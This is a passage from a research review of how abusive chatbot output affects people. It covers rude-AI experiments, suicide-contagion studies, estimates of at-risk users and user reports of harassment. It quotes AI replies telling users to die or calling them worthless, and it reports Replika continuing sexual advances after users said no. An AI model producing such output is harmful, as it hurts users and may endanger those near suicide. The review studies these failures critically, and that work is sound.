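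In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) had 40 people play a 35-round game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper encouraged half of them with comments such as that they were great players, and told the other half that they were terrible players or that their moves were bizarre. The comments were scripted and did not depend on how well anyone played.

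In each round, players chose one of eight gates. Every gate had a reward, a penalty and a stated probability that a guard was behind it. Choosing an unguarded gate earned the reward, and choosing a guarded one cost the penalty. Roth and colleagues measured how rationally people chose with a standard formula:

P(gate i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the expected payoff from gate i, and the sum runs over all eight gates. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and a player with a higher λ favours the better gates more strongly. The estimated λ was 0.51 for disparaged players and 0.58 for encouraged ones. If one gate was worth a point more than another, disparaged players were about 1.66 times as likely to choose it as the other, compared with 1.79 times for encouraged players.

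The difference is small, and Roth and colleagues give no significance test for it. Among a selected group who stayed for a second session, the disparaged players had chosen more rationally in the first session, with a λ of 0.39 against 0.23. Sixteen of the 20 disparaged players beat the robot, as did 15 of the 20 encouraged players. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the insults made people play worse.

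The evidence on mood is better. Players the robot disparaged felt significantly less happy afterwards than players it encouraged, and they liked the activity less. But no group played with a silent robot, so the difference could come from encouragement cheering people up, disparagement upsetting them, or both.

Players didn't learn their results until all the rounds were over, so they had no score to check the robot's comments against. One player whom the robot had disparaged said, "It kept making me doubt myself." Another player disliked some of the robot's remarks but said, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it". This reasoning is close to Strawson's, but it apparently didn't stop the remarks from being unpleasant.

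### A deliberately rude language model

For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Does it matter who is rude?*, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat for about four minutes with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Ludlage instructed the model to be either polite or rude. Some participants were told beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot and others that they would be talking to another participant, but everyone talked to the model. The software added typing delays to the supposedly human conversations to make them more convincing.

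Straight afterwards, participants rated six negative feelings from 1 to 5, including distress, anger and nervousness.

| What participants thought they were talking to | Average negative feeling, polite chat | Average negative feeling, rude chat | Anger, polite chat | Anger, rude chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 1.75 | 2.65 | 1.49 | 2.64 |
| A human | 1.79 | 3.20 | 1.58 | 3.65 |

Rudeness upset people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. Their negative feelings were 0.90 points higher after a rude chat than after a polite one, a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large by the usual convention. The rude model also challenged and contradicted people, so part of the effect may come from arguing rather than the tone.

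Ludlage concludes that tone matters far more than whether people think they are talking to a human or a chatbot. Anger was the only negative feeling that differed significantly between the two labels. But only 45 people had a rude conversation, too few to rule out a broader difference. Rudeness raised negative feelings by 1.41 points under the human label and by a little under two-thirds as much under the chatbot label, a gap that chance could explain. Ten of the 44 people in the human conditions also voiced doubts that their partner was human, which would tend to make the two labels look more alike.

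Participants' comments suggest one reason the label might matter. Several people who knew they were talking to a rude chatbot found it funny or sassy, while people who believed they were talking to a rude human more often described feeling attacked. Others found the rude chatbot offensive or even felt sad. Some users might laugh at a mild insult like Yuanbao's "get lost", but they seem less likely to laugh at a detailed argument for their own death.

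### Criticism from AI and from people

Several experiments on workplace feedback keep the criticism almost identical and change only its source. They help separate different reactions, although in most of them participants only imagine the situation.

*The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 772 people in total. In the first two, employees in China and then in the United States imagined receiving a report that ranked their work in the bottom 30% of their department. The third gave Chinese employees a real task, proposing ideas for an office coffee area, and then false feedback that ranked their ideas in the bottom 30%. The manager and company were still fictional.

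*Shame or Anger?* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asked 265 people how a fictional employee would feel after criticism. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (Marót, Palcsó and Szabó, 2026), 192 Hungarian employees imagined a mild performance review with both praise and criticism. The table compares the reviews written entirely by humans with those written entirely by AI.

| Experiment | Situation | Measure and scale | Human source | AI source |
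|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, China | Imagined | Shame, 1–5 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| | | Self-efficacy, 1–5 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| Li and colleagues, United States | Imagined | Shame, 1–5 | 3.47 | 3.05 |
| | | Self-efficacy, 1–5 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| Li and colleagues, China | Real task, false feedback | Shame, 1–5 | 3.04 | 2.67 |
| | | Self-efficacy, 1–5 | 2.83 | 2.46 |
| Liao and colleagues | Imagined, about someone else | Shame, 1–5 | 3.57 | 2.88 |
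| | | Anger, 1–5 | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| Marót and colleagues | Imagined | How good the feedback feels, 1–7 | 4.76 | 3.86 |
| | | Rumination, 1–7 | 3.64 | 3.45 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last.

People consistently report more shame when a manager criticises them than when an AI does, which fits the idea that shame depends on how someone else sees you. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, however, the difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and average shame after the AI's criticism was still above the middle of the scale.

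Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task well, was lower after the AI's criticism in all three experiments. The gap was about 0.25 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.8 in the American one. Li and colleagues argue that people see AI as more objective than a manager and so take its criticism more seriously. If so, criticism from a machine can hurt even though the machine has no opinion of the reader.

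Their third experiment only partly supports this explanation. Before the task, participants took a test on AI, and the researchers falsely told some that they had beaten 90% of people and others that they had beaten only 10%. The source of the criticism affected self-efficacy only in the group that thought it knew a lot about AI. Self-efficacy after the AI's criticism was similar in the two groups, at 2.40 and 2.52, but after the manager's criticism it was 3.07 in the supposedly knowledgeable group and 2.61 in the other. People who had just been told they were experts may have found it easier to dismiss a manager's criticism. None of the three experiments included a group that received no criticism, so they can't show how much either source lowered confidence overall.

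This loss of confidence probably matters more for insults about someone's work than for extreme abuse. When Yuanbao generated a question about whether a user couldn't debug the code himself, the user might have taken it as a judgement from software that is good at coding. Users have less reason to believe "You are a stain on the universe", because no software could have measured that.

Liao and colleagues found that AI criticism causes more anger, which seems to contradict Ludlage's finding, but the situations are very different. An employee may be angry about an automated evaluation because it could affect their career and they can't argue with it. A rude chat with a stranger has no such consequences. Liao and colleagues' participants were also guessing at someone else's feelings, and their average anger ratings were low for both sources.

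The results from Marót and colleagues are harder to apply to chatbots because a human manager remained responsible in every version. In the AI version, the manager passed on AI-generated feedback without changing it. Participants expected this to damage their relationship with the manager, so they may have disliked the manager's lack of effort more than the feedback itself.

### Do people get over it faster?

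Researchers who study exclusion distinguish people's immediate, reflexive reaction from their later reflection on what happened. Someone who knows that a machine wrote the abuse might at first feel as hurt as if a person had written it, but find it easier to dismiss later.

A 2025 study by Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier of rejected job applicants fits this idea. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) summarises the results. Immediate emotions did not differ significantly between people rejected by a human and those rejected by an algorithm. But people rejected by a human reported more rumination, meaning repeated dwelling on what had happened, by 0.51 standard deviations, and more self-blame, by 0.46.

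Applicants also more often attributed a rejection by an algorithm to their failure to match some impersonal criterion, while they more often attributed a rejection by a person to a weak application or better candidates.

The contrast between immediate and later reactions is not clear-cut. Immediate negative emotion was also higher after human rejection, by 0.33 standard deviations, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Human rejection may have been somewhat worse both immediately and later.

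Marót and colleagues found no significant difference in rumination, but their participants only predicted how much they would dwell on a mild, imagined review. People may be poor at predicting this, and the review gave them little to dwell on. The job-rejection study is therefore the better guide, although a rejection is very different from abuse. That study and the evidence on how people explain exclusion by robots give some reason to expect that most users will recover faster from a chatbot's insult than from a person's. A user attached to a companion chatbot, however, may find it much harder to dismiss the insult as a malfunction.

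### The gap between these experiments and severe abuse

The treatment in all of these experiments was far milder than the worst known outputs. Participants were not thrown a ball, were told they were terrible at a game, or read that their work ranked in the bottom 30%. Ludlage's instructions to the rude model banned slurs, threats and hateful content.

Labeling a message as machine-written may reduce the harm of severe abuse more or less than it reduces the harm of mild abuse. Extreme abuse is more obviously a malfunction, so it may be easier to dismiss than a plausible criticism. It is also more frightening, and fear may depend less on whether the reader believes a mind is behind the words. An experiment showing that the label reduces anger at a rude remark therefore doesn't show how much it reduces fear after a message wishing the reader dead.

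The participants were also unlike the users most at risk of harm. Weschke and Niedeggen's volunteers reported no history of psychiatric disorders, and Ludlage's were mostly young and highly educated. The groups were too small to detect rare but serious reactions. Only 25 people talked to the rude model while knowing it was a chatbot. Even if a later check had found no lasting harm in any of them, the true rate could still be up to about 12%, by the rule of three.

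Ethical limits make it difficult to run better experiments. Researchers could perhaps test harsher abuse if they warned participants first, but the warning would remove the surprise. Ludlage's study did not need formal approval under Leiden University's checklist, partly because it did not expose anyone to offensive content.

Longer follow-up would help, but even a year of it could underestimate the harm to someone like Reddy. At the end of the chat, Ludlage told participants that the rudeness was a deliberate part of the experiment. Researchers have to give this kind of explanation after deceiving people, and it probably cuts short any lasting distress. Reddy got no such explanation when Gemini told him to die.

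## What can a message urging suicide or self-harm do to a vulnerable reader?

A message from an AI system telling the reader to die would probably frighten most people without doing lasting harm. It could be dangerous for someone already considering suicide, though nobody has measured how dangerous. Researchers know more about the effects of questions about suicidal thoughts, which do not seem to make those thoughts worse on average, and of depictions of suicide, some of which probably lead a few people to imitate them. The evidence on direct instructions to die consists mostly of a few cases in which a human urged another person to kill themselves.

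Although readers at risk make up a small share of chatbot users, there are many of them. Figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) imply that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Questions about suicide

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies in which researchers asked participants about suicide or showed them related material. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the fall was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. These results run against a common worry among clinicians and ethics committees that asking people about suicide might put the idea into their heads.

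That fall was measured by comparing people before and after the questions, so some of them might have improved anyway. Studies that compare people who were asked with people who weren't avoid this problem. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight such studies and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress, although they want more good trials before drawing a firm conclusion. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm either.

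Repeated questions about suicide also seem safe for most people. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study in which higher-risk children answered a short suicide screen every week. Answering it one week did not predict a positive result the next (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.47), though that interval is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

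An average effect close to zero can hide a few bad reactions. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a four-week study, frequent questions did not make patients worse overall, but a few gave negative feedback. Some participants in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* also reported ill effects when surveyed a week or two after the questions had ended. The survey had no question about whether anyone had felt better, so it was likely to make the questions look worse than they were.

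This research is reassuring about a chatbot that asks a distressed user whether they are thinking of suicide, but it is much less relevant to a chatbot that tells them to die. A question leaves the answer open and usually comes from someone who wants to help. The studies suggest that merely raising the subject of suicide doesn't cause harm, so any harm from "please die" would have to come from what the message urges and what it implies about the reader.

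### Depictions of suicide and self-harm

The clearest evidence that media can increase suicide comes from news coverage. A 2020 BMJ meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies that compared suicide rates before and after media reports. After coverage of a celebrity's suicide, the rate rose by 13% (rate ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.18), usually over about a month. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no detectable effect (rate ratio 1.002).

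These studies count deaths across whole populations, so they can't show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Grief for the celebrity or other events in the same weeks could explain part of the rise. But an economic downturn, for example, would not explain why deaths rose most for the method in the news, which looks much more like imitation. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most of the research supports a causal link. Media can also be protective, for instance through stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis.

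The effect on any one person is tiny. If one person in 100,000 normally dies by suicide in a given month, a 13% rise adds about one death per 770,000 people. Coverage of a celebrity's death matters because it reaches so many people at once, a few of whom are already close to an attempt.

Research on self-harm posts follows individuals, so it is a little closer to the case of a chatbot user. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later. The 729 people who answered both times were mostly women. At the first survey, 43% had seen an Instagram post that showed someone deliberately harming themselves, and four-fifths of them had come across it by accident. Nearly a third of those who had seen such a post said they had then done the same or something very similar to themselves.

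The researchers then tested whether seeing these posts predicted how people were doing a month later. They adjusted for age, gender, education, race, exposure to suicide stories from other sources, and each person's earlier answer to the same question. The table shows how much of the variation between people the Instagram posts helped explain beyond these factors. The last column adds an adjustment for suicide risk at the first survey.

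| Outcome at the second survey | Extra variation explained | After adjustment for initial suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Reasons for living | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Hopelessness | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Suicide risk score | 0.7% | Not applicable |
| Suicide plans | 0.5% (not significant) | 0.1% (not significant) |

Arendt and colleagues argue that if the link existed only because vulnerable people saw more of these posts, it should have disappeared after adjusting for how people were at the start. This holds only if the first survey measured vulnerability well. For self-harm, it asked whether people had ever done it. Someone who did it once at school and someone who does it every week would both answer yes, but the second person is more likely to do it again within a month and probably more likely to have seen such posts.

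The follow-up figure for self-harm also seems implausibly high. At the first survey, 28% of those who answered said they had ever harmed themselves. A month later, 19% said they had done so since then. The follow-up question still contained the word "ever", so some people may have answered about their whole lives. The researchers also found no dose–response pattern, although their measure distinguished only between "just once" and "more than once". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers* acknowledges that people knew the survey was partly about suicide, which may have attracted those already concerned with it.

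The link held even among people who had come across the posts by accident, much as a student using a chatbot for homework might come across an unprompted message about death.

Wider reviews have similar findings but don't establish cause and effect. *Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media* (Susi et al., 2023) found 15 studies of such images, and all 15 reported harmful effects, though this count doesn't show how large the harm was. The images can also do some good, for instance by making people feel less alone or encouraging them to recover.

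A news report or an Instagram post can prompt imitation because it shows a person who has attempted suicide or self-harmed, which can make the act seem normal or possible. Gemini's message to Reddy described no such person and no method, so the 13% figure doesn't apply to it. The research on depictions still makes it more plausible that words on a screen could lead a few people who are already close to suicide or self-harm to act.

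### Telling someone to die

In 1981 the psychologist Leon Mann examined newspaper accounts of 21 episodes in which a crowd watched someone threaten to jump. In 10 of them, people in the crowd jeered or urged the person on. Mann was studying what makes crowds cruel, and found that darkness and a large crowd both seemed to contribute. It isn't possible to tell from the accounts whether the shouting changed what anyone did.

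People can also encourage suicide from a distance, over the internet. Westerlund and colleagues published a case study in 2015 of a man who announced his suicide on a Swedish forum. Some users encouraged him and others tried to talk him out of it, and he died. Courts in the United States have also convicted people who used texts or online chats to press someone to go through with a suicide. These cases show that encouragement can precede a death, but the people being encouraged had usually been planning suicide already. Nobody can tell from a single case whether they would have lived if nobody had encouraged them.

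Surveys of forum users have the same difficulty on a larger scale. A 2011 study by Dunlop and colleagues followed 719 Americans aged 14 to 24 for about a year. Those who had come across suicide stories on online discussion forums later had more suicidal thoughts, while those who had seen them on social networking sites did not. The forums may have increased these thoughts, or people whose thoughts were already worsening may have sought them out. Susi and colleagues cite research that links suicide-related sites to more self-harm and stronger suicidal intent, but they note that young people who already harm themselves commonly use these sites. Forums also mix sympathy, practical discussion and encouragement, so an average across their users can't isolate the effect of being told to die.

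Hostile replies to self-harm pictures seem too rare to study easily, even on Instagram. Arendt and colleagues describe an earlier analysis which found that most comments under such pictures were neutral or sympathetic and only a few were hostile.

No controlled study appears to have estimated how much an instruction to die raises anyone's risk. An experiment would be unethical, and researchers would have trouble finding a comparison group for people who received such a message by chance. In the human cases, the person doing the encouraging often kept it up for days or weeks, sometimes offered companionship, and wanted the other person to act. These differences would tend to make human encouragement more dangerous than a single message from Gemini.

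### Why the same message can be trivial or dangerous

In 2005 the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed an influential account of why people want to die. He emphasised two states of mind. Perceived burdensomeness is the belief that other people would be better off without you. Thwarted belongingness is the feeling of being alone and cared about by nobody. He argued that the desire for suicide is strongest in people who feel both and have lost hope that either will change. Most people who feel this way never attempt suicide, because an attempt also requires overcoming a strong natural fear of pain and death.

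The Gemini message fits this theory well. It described Reddy as "not needed" and a burden on society. The questionnaire that Arendt and colleagues used to measure suicide risk includes a very similar statement, "I feel people would be better off if I were dead".

A reader who has never had thoughts like those in the message will probably find it bizarre. It may scare them, as it did Reddy, but they have a lifetime of evidence that it is wrong. Someone who has such thoughts most days might take the message as confirmation of what they already believe.

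This argument has limits. Perceived burdensomeness usually concerns family and friends, and a chatbot that has received only homework questions has no information about whether someone's family would miss them. The evidence for the theory is also modest. In 2017 the psychologist Carol Chu and colleagues combined results from 122 samples and found the links Joiner had predicted, but they were fairly weak. Nobody has shown that an insult from a machine can make someone believe they are a burden.

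A later theory by David Klonsky and Alexis May gives more weight to what keeps people alive. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) summarises its three steps. Pain combined with hopelessness makes a person want to die. The wish grows stronger when the pain outweighs their connection to other people. They may then make an attempt if they are capable of it, for example because they have lost their fear of pain.

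On this account, the people around a reader matter as much as the message. Reddy's sister was sitting next to him. By contrast, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case did not involve abuse, and neither do most of the lawsuits that families have brought after long, affectionate conversations with chatbots. But if a chatbot sent a hostile message to someone that isolated, nobody close to them would know that they needed help.

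Timing matters too, because suicidal crises can be short. In a study published in 2009, Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had first thought of that attempt ten minutes or less before making it. Many of them had presumably been in distress for much longer. Still, a message that someone could dismiss one day might reach them at a much worse moment the next.

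How upset a reader is may be a poor guide to how much danger they are in. In the Instagram survey, 59% of those who had seen self-harm posts said the posts disturbed them. Being disturbed had no significant link with self-harm, suicidal thoughts or suicide risk, and disturbed people had slightly more reasons for living. People who had imagined doing the same thing to themselves were worse off on nearly every measure, and imagining it had a correlation of 0.34 with self-harm. If chatbot users are similar, someone who is horrified by an abusive message and complains about it may be safer than someone who reads it and quietly agrees.

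### How many users are at risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Multiplying the two gives

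800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of the share. If the share has stayed the same, every additional 100 million weekly users would add 150,000 people.

The true number could be well below 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If only 0.05% of users were at risk, and the system caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, it would flag about 0.145% of all users. That is almost exactly the published figure, yet fewer than a third of those flagged would be real cases. Moore and colleagues found a smaller share of false alarms in their study of people harmed by chatbots. Two of them read the 81 messages that an AI model had marked as suicidal and agreed with the model on 69. But suicidal messages were far more common in those logs than in ordinary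 use, which makes false alarms a smaller share of the messages flagged.

The estimate also includes only users who reveal their state to ChatGPT, so it would miss a suicidal student who only asks about homework. In a US government survey for 2023, 5% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year, 1.4% had made a plan and 0.6% had attempted it. These annual figures for one country aren't directly comparable with a weekly figure for ChatGPT's users worldwide, but they suggest that 0.15% a week isn't surprisingly high, and that many more users have such thoughts at some point in a year.

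Users who are emotionally attached to a chatbot may also be vulnerable. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these users may also be suicidal, but the company did not publish how many.

### When a rare message meets a rare state

An AI system very rarely tells someone to die, and a given user is very rarely close to suicide. With enough conversations, the two will still coincide. The expected number of such cases in a year is

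E = M × p × r

Here M is the number of replies that at-risk users receive in a year, p is the chance that an average reply urges its reader to die, and r is how many times as likely such a reply is in conversations with at-risk users as in the average conversation. If such replies are unrelated to whether the user is at risk, r is 1.

OpenAI's published data allow a rough estimate of M. Chatterji and colleagues reported in 2025 that 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. If 1.2 million at-risk users send messages at the same rate as other users, they receive about 1.6 billion replies a year. Nobody has published p, so the table uses several values.

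| Chance that an average reply urges its reader to die | Expected cases a year if r = 1 | Expected cases a year if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 160 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 100 million | 16 | 160 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.6 | 16 |

The rate in the top row is almost certainly too high for ChatGPT. Its users would receive about a trillion replies a year, so a rate of one in 10 million would mean it told about 100,000 people a year to die. Surely many more people would have posted screenshots than have done so. Even the bottom row implies about a thousand people a year, which still seems high given how few cases have become public. The number of cases among at-risk users could therefore be around one or two a year, or lower, unless r is large. Other products may have higher rates. Most of these messages would not lead to a death, since most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt.

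There is good reason to think r could be large, because replies about death are more likely when the conversation is already about death. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of suicidal messages. In ordinary ChatGPT use, Williams and colleagues found self-harm content in at most 5.6 replies per 100,000. The comparison is very loose, because Moore's logs came from people whom chatbots had harmed, the two studies defined harmful replies differently, and neither figure is specific to hostile replies. Still, the gap is so wide that dangerous replies are unlikely to be spread evenly across conversations.

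Chatbots also failed simulated users in crisis. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used 18 real cases of harm to build 2,160 scenarios, and tested four models on each. Another AI model judged that 37% of the replies made further harm more likely. That figure can't be used to estimate how often real chatbots do damage, because the scenarios were modelled on known failures and the judging model was given each reply without the earlier conversation. The test also included no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it can't be used to estimate r.

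Newer safeguards tend to lower r. OpenAI now moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, and it reports over 95% reliability in long test conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. If a user's distress triggers extra protection, r could be below 1 for people who say openly that they are suicidal.

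But Transluce ran an average of only about 650 conversations per version. By the rule of three, even if a version never failed in those conversations, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in 220, so the test would almost certainly miss an outburst that happens once in a hundred million replies.

Safeguards that look for distress may also miss conversations about grim subjects in which the user doesn't openly express distress. A suicidal student could have asked the same homework questions as Reddy. If grim subjects make hostile replies more likely, that student would face a higher risk without any added protection. OpenAI could estimate r for its users, because it already has one system that looks for signs of suicidal intent and another that looks for harassing replies.

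## What have users reported after abuse or harassment by chatbots?

Hundreds of people have complained publicly that a chatbot insulted them or made sexual advances they didn't want. Many described disgust, anger or fear, and a few described panic attacks or lost sleep. These complaints are the most direct evidence of harm from abusive output. But most concern one companion app, Replika, and all come from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how often such messages hurt users or how long the harm usually lasts.

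### Sexual harassment by Replika

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and longer reviews, then used software to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. An OpenAI model picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of unwanted sexual behaviour. The researchers read them all and rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

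Longer reviews, which are the most likely to describe lasting effects, were dropped to save money on the automated step. The remaining 800 reviews described the following problems, sometimes more than one per review.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued despite the user's discomfort or objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
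| Sexual content used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety controls that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The researchers did not count how many advances were unprompted. The closest category is early advances: one user reported sexual messages within five minutes of starting, and another got an offer of blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message. "Unwanted" is also broader than "unprompted", since some users who complained had paid for the romantic-partner setting and objected only to how far the chatbot went.

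There is stronger evidence that advances continued after users objected. Of the 483 reviews with enough detail to classify, 37% described this. Users had tried to stop the advances by typing "no" and "stop", voting the messages down, or setting the chatbot to act as a brother.

Complaints of harassment never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. They rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika let its avatars send selfies, and apparently peaked that December, when male avatars could send erotic ones too. They fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The peak came just before the press began covering the problem, so news coverage is unlikely to explain it, and the company's product decisions are a more plausible cause.

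Namvarpour and colleagues did not count emotional reactions such as disgust or fear either, but they describe many. Reviewers repeatedly called the chatbot creepy or disgusting. Some felt watched because the chatbot had claimed to see them through the camera or to have recorded a video of them. One reported many panic attacks, and sleepless nights because the chatbot had said it would chase them. Another had installed the app to help with anxiety and wrote that it had "traumatized" them and that they were crying. The 21 reviewers who said they were minors tended to express disgust rather than fear. The researchers reworded all the reviews to protect privacy, so individual words may not be the reviewers' own.

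The researchers conclude that the harm from such harassment "is not diminished by the non-human nature of the perpetrator". Their data can't support this, because they had no comparison group of people harassed by humans. Some reviewers also believed that employees were watching them and typing the messages. They were reacting to a suspected human stalker, so their fear is weak evidence of how people respond to abuse they know came from a machine.

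### Insults and encouragement of suicide

Sexual advances are a different kind of harm from a message like Gemini's "Please die". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine harms closer to that message in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, drawn from posts and screenshots from March 2017 to March 2023 on the largest Replika forum on Reddit. Two researchers sorted 2,000 excerpts by hand into 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

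Verbal abuse made up 6.4% of the harmful instances (658 of 10,314) and about 1.9% of all excerpts. Verbal abuse and biased opinions together made up 9.4% of the harmful instances. Messages that encouraged or trivialised self-harm or suicide made up 2.9% of the harmful instances and about 0.9% of all excerpts.

Even these figures may be too high. The full analysis classified 29.3% of the excerpts as harmful, but the human coders had found harm in only 22.7% of their random sample. The definition of verbal abuse also includes insults aimed at other people.

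Some of the abuse was clearly directed at the user. When one user asked Replika what it had learned about them, it replied, "You're a failure." Other users received "You're worthless" and "You can't even get a girlfriend". In one exchange, the chatbot suggested that a user might as well kill themselves, and the shocked user asked whether it had really said that. But other excerpts came from role-play, or from a popular challenge in which users gave the chatbot virtual weapons to see what it would do. The earlier study of companion chatbots on Reddit likewise found that either side could start a harmful exchange.

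Users' reactions ranged from discomfort to swearing at the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues counted any negative emotion towards Replika's behaviour as actual harm, but gave no separate total for these cases. They also did not study what happened afterwards, and a user who swore at the chatbot may have been upset only briefly.

*Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, describes companion chatbots that unexpectedly expressed guilt or suicidal feelings, or shamed the user. Nearly all of these users said they were trying to build a positive relationship. A companion that appears suicidal could upset an attached user more than an insult would, because the user may feel responsible for it.

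### Reports from people with mental illness

The users most at risk of serious harm are hard to identify in app reviews. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a group more likely to include them. The survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, covered 283 adults, nearly all recruited through a paid testing platform. Participants had to live in the United States, have personal experience of mental illness, and have already suffered a negative psychological effect from a chatbot. They described 290 usable episodes, 70.3% involving ChatGPT and only 8.3% involving Character.AI or Replika.

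The researchers identified 19 harmful AI behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 kinds of personal context from these accounts. The behaviours fall into four groups: harmful or inappropriate content, manipulation, breaches of trust and safety, and poor delivery. The effects include distress, a worse self-image and worsening mental illness. The contexts include a person's mood at the time, past trauma and a lack of social ties.

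Hostile replies fall mainly under poor delivery, which includes a category for rude, aggressive or dismissive language. One participant said the chatbot took a condescending tone about their Mormon faith. Another said the chatbot's judgmental language about their mental health condition implied they were a "lost cause". A third called a reply "borderline offensive" and said it made them feel even worse about themselves. These replies were far milder than Gemini's message. The questionnaire listed bullying, threats and offensive language as answers, but Chandra and colleagues do not appear to report how many people chose them.

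About half of the episodes interfered with daily activities, and most effects began immediately. The table shows how long people said they lasted.

| Reported duration | Share of the 290 episodes |
|---|---|
| No lasting effect | 13.8% |
| Less than a week | 34.1% |
| A week to a month | 27.6% |
| One to three months | 10.3% |
| Three to six months | 6.6% |
| Six months to a year | 3.8% |
| More than a year | 3.8% |

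In 52% of episodes, the effect lasted longer than a week. This is much worse than the laboratory experiments suggest, but the figure covers every kind of bad experience, including wrong information and refusals to help. Participants also had to report harm to take part and received about $10 for doing so, which gave some of them a reason to exaggerate.

Another reason for caution about the durations is that some people probably answered a question that didn't apply to them. The survey asked how much longer the effect would last, if it was still going on. The researchers list 250 answers, the same as the number of episodes with any lasting effect, even though 99 of those effects had reportedly lasted less than a week.

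The survey is more useful for showing what makes a reply hurtful. One person with anxiety asked a chatbot for ways to calm down, and its refusal to help made the anxiety worse, even though the reply contained no insult.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), by Li, Ma and colleagues, describes a similar case from its analysis of Reddit discussions of seven chatbots between November 2022 and June 2025. A ChatGPT reply hurt a cancer patient by implying that a better diet and more exercise might have prevented the disease. The subject was already painful because other people had made similar remarks to the patient.

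Li and colleagues used an AI model to sort complaints into seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risks. Safety problems made up 6.39% of the reported risks, far less than the share for unreliable answers. The framework has no category for abuse of the user, and the model put the cancer patient's complaint under unfair bias rather than safety. Gemini had significantly fewer safety complaints than expected, although the study period included its message to Vidhay Reddy. Because a message wishing the user dead counts the same as a piece of bad technical advice, a rare but extreme failure barely affects the totals.

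### How selection distorts the numbers

Together, these sources leave little doubt that companion chatbots have insulted and harassed users who didn't want it. Individual reviewers may lie or exaggerate, but hundreds of them described similar behaviour, the complaints rose and fell with changes to the product, and many Reddit users posted screenshots. The reports also show the forms the abuse takes and some of the circumstances that make it worse.

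They can't be turned into a rate, because people who have had a bad experience may be more or less likely than others to write a review. The two rates are related as follows:

odds of harassment among reviewers = odds among all users × (h / o)

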